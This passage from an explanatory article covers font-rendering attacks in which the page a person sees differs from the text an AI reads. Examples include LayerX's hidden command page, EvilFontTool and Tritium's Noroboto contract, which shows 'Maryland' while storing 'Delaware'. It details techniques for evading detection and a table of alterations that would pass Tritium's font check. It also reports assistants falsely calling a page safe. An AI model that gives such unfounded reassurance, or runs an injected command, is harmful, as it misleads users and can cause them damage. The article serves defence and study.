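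LayerX suggests fetching the font and inspecting its character map for odd substitutions. This would probably have worked in this test, but not against a font with redrawn letters and an unchanged map. Mynavi News mentions reading the glyphs themselves, which would cover both cases.

The results could then feed into a risk score. LayerX would raise it if the visible text didn't resemble the stored text, if only the visible text contained commands, or if the page hid large passages.

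LayerX's last recommendation is that assistants avoid strong claims such as "The page is safe" if they can't render the page, analyse its fonts or compare the two versions. This wouldn't detect any attacks, but it would have prevented the false reassurance, which was the most harmful part of the answers in the test. The difficulty is making the warning specific, because people would soon stop reading the same caution on every page.

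Other researchers have built defences that analyse the page as it appears on screen. *PP3D* (2025) describes one that runs in the browser and uses a screenshot, together with the text that OCR finds in it, to detect pages that manipulate visitors into actions such as clicking "Allow" or "Download". According to *PP3D*, attackers often use remapped fonts to disguise such words in the HTML. The system's OCR reads the words that visitors see, so it should also be able to read LayerX's green message.

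### Agents that see the page

An agent that reads screenshots would have had the green instructions in its input. Nobody appears to have published a test of such an agent on LayerX's page or a similar one by December 2026, so the evidence comes from related problems.

Some of the browser agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) rely on the HTML or the accessibility tree instead of looking at the screen. They should therefore receive the fan fiction and the gibberish, as the assistants in LayerX's test did, even if a real browser has drawn the page. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that designers often combine screenshots with a text outline of the page because neither is complete on its own.

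*WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that works mainly from screenshots and has encountered anti-scraping fonts on live websites. These sites stored digits as rarely used codes, as Maoyan did. The agent also has a tool that reads stored text, but it is instructed to use the tool only to verify a value it has already read from the screenshot. The tool replaces each unusual code with a question mark and reports how many it replaced. The designers chose not to discard whole passages because on one site only 3.5% of a line was scrambled, and that was the value the agent needed.

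The question marks wouldn't appear on LayerX's page, where the gibberish consists of ordinary letters and digits, but the agent could still read the message in its screenshot.

An agent that receives both a screenshot and the page's stored text has to choose between them when they differ, and many current models choose badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, gave models real screenshots that included an easily read piece of text, such as "Reservations". They replaced that text in the stored version with other text from the page, such as "Budget Truck", and asked the models what the screen displayed.

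GPT-5.4 answered 93% of the 120 questions correctly when it had only the image. When it also had the altered text, it gave the altered answer 55% of the time. It switched to the wrong answer on about half of the questions it had got right from the image alone. People who received both versions, but with a different mix of questions, followed the altered text 3% of the time.

Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as the authority reduced those switches from 51% to 5%. But a similar instruction hardly helped when four open models had to click on something. They chose what to click from a list of the page's stored text, and followed the altered text in 92% to 97% of cases. A more elaborate check reduced this to between 28% and 43%. It cropped the picture around the chosen item, tested whether the item matched the goal, and searched the screen for another if it didn't. This required about two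 extra model calls per action.

LayerX's page should be easier for such models than the test by Zhang and colleagues, because one of its texts is readable and the other is gibberish. A page with two fluent texts would be closer to their experiment.

Reading the command also creates a new risk. If an agent can use a terminal as well as a browser, the green message could work as a prompt injection, leading the agent to run the command itself instead of warning the user about it.

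### What the clipboard takes

Copying text from a page copies the stored characters rather than the shapes shown on the screen. A visitor who copied LayerX's green command would get gibberish, and pasting it into a terminal would probably produce only an error. The attack works only if the visitor types out the command as displayed, including the symbols and the numerical address. This makes it more awkward than most ClickFix attacks, in which a website puts the command on the clipboard for the victim to paste. It also supports the developers' view that LayerX's attack requires a lot of effort from its victims.

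An altered font can also make copying text dangerous. In August 2026, the creator of EvilFontTool announced it on Reddit as a tactic for red teams, the security testers who attack an organisation with its permission. OffSeq's *DEFCON* reproduces the announcement. In its main example, the reader sees a harmless command that displays the user's name but copies the file's actual text, a command that deletes the user's files.

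The tool works on web pages, Word documents and PDFs. The creator suggests planting altered text in a company's help-desk instructions, where employees expect commands to copy. Other demonstrations do the reverse, as LayerX did, showing the reader a threat while security software finds harmless text. The announcement gives examples of what the font can do, but no figures for how often it deceives people or security software.

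In response to the LayerX test, Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advised people who check commands with an assistant to copy and paste the exact command they plan to run, and not rely on the assistant's reading of the web page. Whether this works depends on which version of the text is dangerous.

| | LayerX's page | EvilFontTool example |
|---|---|---|
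| On the screen | A dangerous command | A harmless command |
| On the clipboard | Gibberish | A dangerous command |
| What the assistant receives | Gibberish | The dangerous command |
| What would cause harm | Typing the command | Pasting the command |

The advice suits the EvilFontTool example well because the assistant receives the same characters that would reach the terminal, and should recognise a command to delete files. On LayerX's page, however, the assistant receives gibberish and can't assess the command that the visitor would type. If it replied that the gibberish was harmless, the visitor might then type the real command from the page.

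The visitor can still benefit from pasting the text if they look at the result. Origo's *Láthatatlan támadás terjed* (2026) lists a difference between displayed and copied text as a warning sign of this kind of attack. On LayerX's page, the difference would be obvious before the assistant answered.

Malwarebytes' wording also works if people take "exact" literally. Someone who plans to type a command should type it into the assistant or send a screenshot, and someone who plans to paste it should paste it into the assistant too. For a long command, it is safer to paste it into a plain text editor first and copy it from there into both the assistant and the terminal, so that both receive the same text.

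Some programs add a check when people paste. In text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, explains that Windows Terminal warns about pasted text that contains a line break. A line break can act like the Enter key and run the command before the user has read it. Without a line break, the real command waits on the screen in the terminal's own font, and a careful reader can still spot the change. Apple added a prompt for text pasted into the Mac's Terminal in macOS 26.4 (March 2026).

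These warnings could help with the EvilFontTool example, but they wouldn't appear if someone typed LayerX's command by hand. Lawrence also points out that pasted text is harmless 99.99% of the time, so a warning on every paste would annoy people.

A program could warn more selectively by checking where copied text came from. According to text/plain, Chromium and Firefox attach the source's web address to copied text, and other programs can read it. A terminal could then accept a command from a company's own website without a warning and warn about one from an unknown site. But this check would miss the altered help-desk page that EvilFontTool's creator suggests, because its address would belong to the company.

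## Contracts that name one state to the lawyer and another to the AI

LayerX's trick worked only if a visitor typed a command, but with a contract, one wrong word in an AI's summary could mislead a lawyer. Many American contracts name the state whose law will govern a dispute, and lawyers now use AI tools to summarise and review them. In May 2026, Tritium, which makes document software for lawyers, published an agreement that displays "Maryland" where the file stores "Delaware".

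Tritium worked with members of LegalQuants, an invitation-only community for people who have built tools for the legal AI industry, according to the legal AI vendor Spellbook. With ChatGPT's help, they had a first version of their altered font, Noroboto, working within a few hours. During the project they came across the 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues and decided that, because it was already published, they had no reason to keep their own findings secret.

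### A whole document in private-use codes

The first version replaced the text of an agreement with private-use codes, which the embedded font drew as ordinary letters. The letters were as wide as those in the original font, so every line and page still ended in the same place. This matters because page numbers in legal documents can have legal meaning.

At first each letter had a single code. ChatGPT 5.5, working in Codex at a high effort setting, recovered the text in two ways. It solved the code as a simple substitution cipher, and it found the letters' names, which the team had left in the font. The same mistake helped programmers read Qidian's digits.

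The team removed the names and gave each letter four codes, and the program picked one at random each time. They also drew the four versions slightly differently, so that matching outlines wouldn't reveal which codes belonged together. Two letters picked at random from ordinary English match about 6.5% of the time. With four codes per letter, that falls to about 1.6%, which makes the text look much less like a cipher. Some pattern remains, because each code for "e" still appears more often than each code for "z", but the change seemed enough to stop ChatGPT's simple approach.

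The strongest agents read the document anyway by rendering its pages as images and running OCR on them. Free versions of AI models often couldn't summarise the agreement and made up its contents. One suggested that the party disclosing the confidential information was "Google, Inc."

Tritium points out that an attacker benefits even when OCR succeeds, because the reviewing tool gets the text without Word's record of headings, clauses and layout. The tool may then be unable to suggest edits inside the document.

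### One clause, then one word

In the second version, the team scrambled only the passage of a non-disclosure agreement that extended the duty of confidentiality to "successors and assigns", meaning whoever later takes over a party's business or its rights under the contract. They then asked AI tools whether the agreement extended the duty in this way. Some platforms, particularly inexpensive ones, gave the wrong answer for the DOCX (Word) file.

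This file still contained a clue, a run of private-use codes in the middle of normal English. A program can quickly count such codes and report that it can't read part of the contract. It would need to ignore a few legitimate uses, such as bullet points from symbol fonts.

The third version left no such clue, because the stored word "Delaware" is correctly spelled and makes sense in a clause about governing law. Every platform the team tried reported Delaware for the DOCX file, and most did so for the PDF.

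| Version | The lawyer reads | The file stores | Sign of trouble in the stored text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agreement scrambled | The agreement | Private-use codes | All of it is unreadable | Strong agents recovered the text |
| One clause scrambled | A clause on successors | Private-use codes | One passage is unreadable | Some tools gave a wrong answer for DOCX |
| One word replaced | Maryland | Delaware | None | All gave the wrong state for DOCX, and most for PDF |

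The replacement needs more than one altered font, because the stored "e" has to appear as both "a" and "d". The team withheld the code for the second and third versions, but its example files are public, so others can test them.

Tritium doesn't name most of the platforms or say how often the team tried each one, so it is unclear how many platforms "all" covers. It also reports no results for the same agreements in an ordinary font. This is a real gap for the hidden clause, because a cheap model might overlook a line about successors even in plain print. It matters less for the replaced word, although a model guessing the governing law might well name Delaware because it is such a common choice in American contracts.

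Tritium also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its post goes on to describe a defence for its own product.

### Whether the agents were lazy

The team suggests that AI agents are "somewhat lazy" and that an agent that finds valid text accepts it to avoid rendering the document and running OCR. They expect the problem to be worse in longer documents.

Their results fit this. Strong agents could render a page as an image and read it, because they did so when the stored text was useless. When the file contained a normal sentence about Delaware, they apparently didn't render the page.

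But the agents may have had no reason to be suspicious. A lawyer who receives an ordinary email doesn't photograph the screen to check the letters, and nobody would call that lazy. Some platforms may also extract the text before passing it to the model, in which case the model had no choice about how to read the document.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested seven commercial AI services with altered PDFs. How badly a service did depended mainly on the software it used to prepare the PDF. One web service ignored the altered text in short PDFs but picked it up in longer ones, possibly because it switched from page images to extracted text. This matches the team's prediction about length, but the service's software could have caused it without any decision by the model.

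The team didn't test their explanation. Several experiments with the Maryland agreement could do so:

- Record whether the agent draws the page at all, and whether it has a tool for doing so.
- Add ordinary clauses to make the agreement longer. If the cost of OCR matters, the agent should draw long documents less often than short ones.
- Give the agent a finished OCR copy along with the stored text. If cost was the obstacle, it should now notice the conflict. If it still answers "Delaware", it trusts the stored text for some other reason.
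- Scramble one unimportant word elsewhere in the agreement. The cost of OCR stays the same, so if the agent now draws the page, suspicion made the difference.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often followed altered text instead of a screenshot, which suggests the third experiment may run into trouble.

### Results from other researchers

There appears to be no published replication of Noroboto itself. But independent researchers have produced similar mismatches by other means, with better controls.

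In their closest equivalent, Liu and Ming changed the PDF's character table rather than the shapes of the letters, so that a page displayed "R" and extraction returned "A". Seven of ten PDF programs returned the altered text, as did all six text-extraction tools they tried. Each of the seven AI services gave the false answer for at least 12 of the 25 kinds of mismatch in their study, and the worst did so for 21. The models weren't just guessing, since none of the 1,260 control tests on PDFs with the same visible content and no mismatch produced the false answer.

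LegalQuants later used the same table. *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice* (van der Slikke-Kirillov) describes a PDF that displays a settlement of $1,400,000 in a standard font, while the extracted text gives the amount as $400. A company that sends large settlements to senior staff and small ones to juniors could send this one to a junior.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, looked at Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with ordinary fonts. In one test, a slide displayed "Contractor indemnifies Client" in three text boxes, meaning the contractor would cover the client's losses. The file listed the boxes in reverse order, so some software read the text as "Client indemnifies Contractor". In another, a spreadsheet stored 1,000,000 but used a common number format to display it as $1,000.

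Li gave such files to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026, with ten trials each. The results below are totals for each group.

| On the screen | Misreading | Chat assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Contractor indemnifies Client | Client indemnifies Contractor | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| "authorized", with a hidden "un" before it | "unauthorized" | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

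The chat assistants had to summarise each file, while the coding agents had more specific tasks, so the two columns can't be compared fairly. Comparing the rates within the last column is more useful. The coding agents accepted the wrong total six times as often as the reversed promise, even though all three misreadings look like valid text. If agents trusted any text that looked valid, the rates should have been closer. The way an agent opens a file probably matters as well.

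### Eighty characters and a perfect score

Tritium wanted to keep embedded fonts, because removing them could move the page breaks. Its proposed defence tests each font before using it:

1. The program draws 80 characters from the font, one at a time, and places them side by side. They are the letters of "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" in lower case and then in capitals, followed by the ten digits.
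2. It runs OCR on the picture.
3. It converts the expected text and the OCR result to lower case.
4. It counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn one into the other. (Programmers call this number the Levenshtein distance.)
5. It calculates a score and flags the font if the score is below 1.

score = 1 − (changes needed ÷ number of characters)

Suppose a font swaps the capital "M" and the capital "D". Each appears once in the capitalised sentence, so OCR should read "JUMPS" as "JUDPS" and "DOG" as "MOG". Two errors in 80 characters give a score of 1 − 2/80 = 0.975, and the program flags the font. Tritium ran this test and got a score below 1, while Google's ordinary Noto font scored perfectly.

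Requiring a perfect score makes sense because a forger may need to alter only one character. A single error gives a score of 0.9875, which would pass a threshold of 0.95.

It also leaves no room for OCR mistakes. If OCR reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time, it reads all 80 correctly with probability 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%, so the program flags about 8% of legitimate fonts. At 99% accuracy, it would flag more than half. Ignoring case helps, since an "S" and an "s" drawn alone can look the same, but it doesn't help with a zero and a capital "O".

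The familiar sentence could also cause the check to miss an altered font. Some OCR programs correct doubtful letters to form known words, and one might change JUDPS to JUMPS. Random letters would reduce this risk. Tritium also uses the OCR built into macOS and Windows, so the same font could pass on one computer and fail on another. Tritium accepts that the check can't guarantee detection.

### Alterations that would pass

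The 80 characters include only 62 different ones, and the program draws each one separately. Several useful alterations would therefore get a perfect score even if the OCR made no mistakes.

| Alteration | Errors | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "M" and "D" swapped | 2 | 0.975 | Flagged |
| Stored "e" drawn as "d" | 3 | 0.9625 | Flagged |
| Stored full stop drawn as a comma | 0 | 1 | Passes |
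| Stored "£" drawn as "$" | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| Private-use code drawn as "e" | 0 | 1 | Passes |
| Stored "Delaware" drawn as "Maryland" by a ligature rule | 0 | 1 | Passes |

A font that draws full stops as commas can change the price a person sees. The stored text "$1.400" appears as "$1,400", but software may read it as one dollar and forty cents.

The private-use row means the check could miss the scrambled versions of Noroboto. A forger would only need to include correct ordinary letters in the font along with the private-use codes. The check has the same gap for letters from other alphabets. The 2017 check by Markwood and colleagues would do better because it tests the characters a document uses rather than a fixed list.

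That approach also works for files that embed only the letters they need, as many do. If a legitimate font has no "q", Tritium's program would probably draw the empty box for a missing character and flag the font.

In response to Tritium's post on Hacker News, PufPufPuf suggested that a ligature would be a simpler way to turn Delaware into Maryland, and echoangle noted that a check of single letters could miss it. Tritium's developer replied that the team weren't font experts and had taken a straightforward route. ShieldFont already uses ligature rules to replace whole words.

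Tritium says that a finished version could use a shaping engine, the software that applies a font's substitution rules. The program would also have to draw the contract's own words, because a rule that acts only on "Delaware" would not change a sentence about a fox and a dog.

The check would also pass the $1,400,000 settlement, because its font has normal shapes and the false text comes from a table elsewhere in the PDF.

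(The published code has one further gap. If a font file holds several fonts, the program returns a score for the first one it can open and never tests the rest.)

### OCR for every document

A law firm could ignore fonts and have software read each document as it appears on the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* states that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, runs OCR on Word and PDF documents when a customer imports them, so the model gets only the text that a person could see. The article is about white and tiny text and gives no test results, but the method should also return "Maryland" from the Noroboto agreement, whether the forger used several fonts, a ligature or a PDF's character table.

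In LegalQuants' next experiment, described in *The Contract That Could Get You Fired*, vdSK put ten contracts in a searchable folder. Four chose Delaware law, but one of those spelled "Delaware" with Cyrillic look-alikes for both "a"s and both "e"s. A search for "Delaware" found only the other three. vdSK expected an AI chatbot to read the altered word correctly if given the contract, but a system that searches first would never pass it that contract. An OCR copy in Latin letters would have put the fourth contract in the results.

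Li estimates that drawing a document and having an AI model read the images costs about 100 times as much as extracting the text, and the gap widens as documents get longer. Ordinary OCR may narrow the gap. Li's own defence, Prism, uses an Office file's markup to work out what Word or Excel would display, usually in about half a millisecond. This suits hidden text and number formats, but the markup gives a font's name but not its letter shapes, so software would still have to draw text set in an altered font.

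OCR can also introduce errors into a genuine contract, and these can be as hard to notice as a forged figure. If OCR misreads one character in a thousand, its copy of a contract with 100 ten-character amounts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong amount.

OCR discards evidence of the mismatch, as it does with homoglyphs. Thomson Reuters urges developers to flag anything suspicious and let a person decide, but a lawyer whose tool correctly reports Maryland would never learn that the other side had stored Delaware in the file. Keeping the extracted text alongside the OCR output would solve this and preserve the document's structure for editing.

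A lawyer can manually check an important clause in seconds by searching the file for "Maryland" or, in Word, changing the clause to another font. Comparing the file with an earlier draft can also help, because the software would mark the word as changed even if it looked the same in both versions.

### What the law might say

The signed page would normally show Maryland, and a printed copy does not record the stored word. The dispute would therefore be more about how the other side came to agree to the contract than about what it says. The electronic file and a record of what the AI tool reported would both be important evidence.

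phuff, a commenter on Tritium's post, thought this was a clear case of fraudulent misrepresentation. Broadly, the victim would have to show that the sender made a false statement, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it, and that the victim did so and was harmed. Knowledge should be the easiest part to prove, since a set of fonts that turns Delaware into Maryland has to be made deliberately.

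Tritium's developer, however, doubted that the stored word was a representation and thought the legal doctrine of mistake might fit better. He also pointed out that it's awkward to tell a judge that you relied on a favorable AI review and never read the contract. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), a law review note on AI in contract drafting and negotiation, discusses the duties of competence and diligence that make this admission especially awkward for lawyers.

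In *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (Kancelaria Skarbiec, 2026), the Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki offers a possible answer. He argues that deceiving the other side's interpreter amounts to deceiving the other side, and that an AI reviewer does an interpreter's job. He cites section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, someone who makes a fraudulent statement to a third person can be liable if they had reason to expect its substance to reach the victim.

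The rule refers to a person, and courts would have to decide whether to extend it to software. Nogacki also has a harder case in mind, in which a contract uses visible but slanted wording to influence an AI. A case involving an altered font should be easier to argue, because the stored word differs from the printed one. The victim would still have to explain why they relied on the tool when the correct word was on the page.

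He recommends working from a document's extracted text, which exposes white lettering. With an altered font such as Noroboto, the extracted text is the false version, so the lawyer also has to look at the page.

A lawyer who sent such a file could face discipline whatever happened to the contract. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to others while representing a client, and its commentary covers statements that are partly true but misleading. Tritium's developer thought the trick would be even riskier in litigation, where lawyers also owe a duty of candour to the court. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for hidden white text, even though no court AI read it.

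Nogacki suggests that contracts include a promise not to add content addressed to automated systems, but a forger could argue that "Delaware" isn't addressed to anyone. A promise that the stored text matches the printed page would cover Noroboto more directly, and the other side could show a breach without proving what its AI had output.
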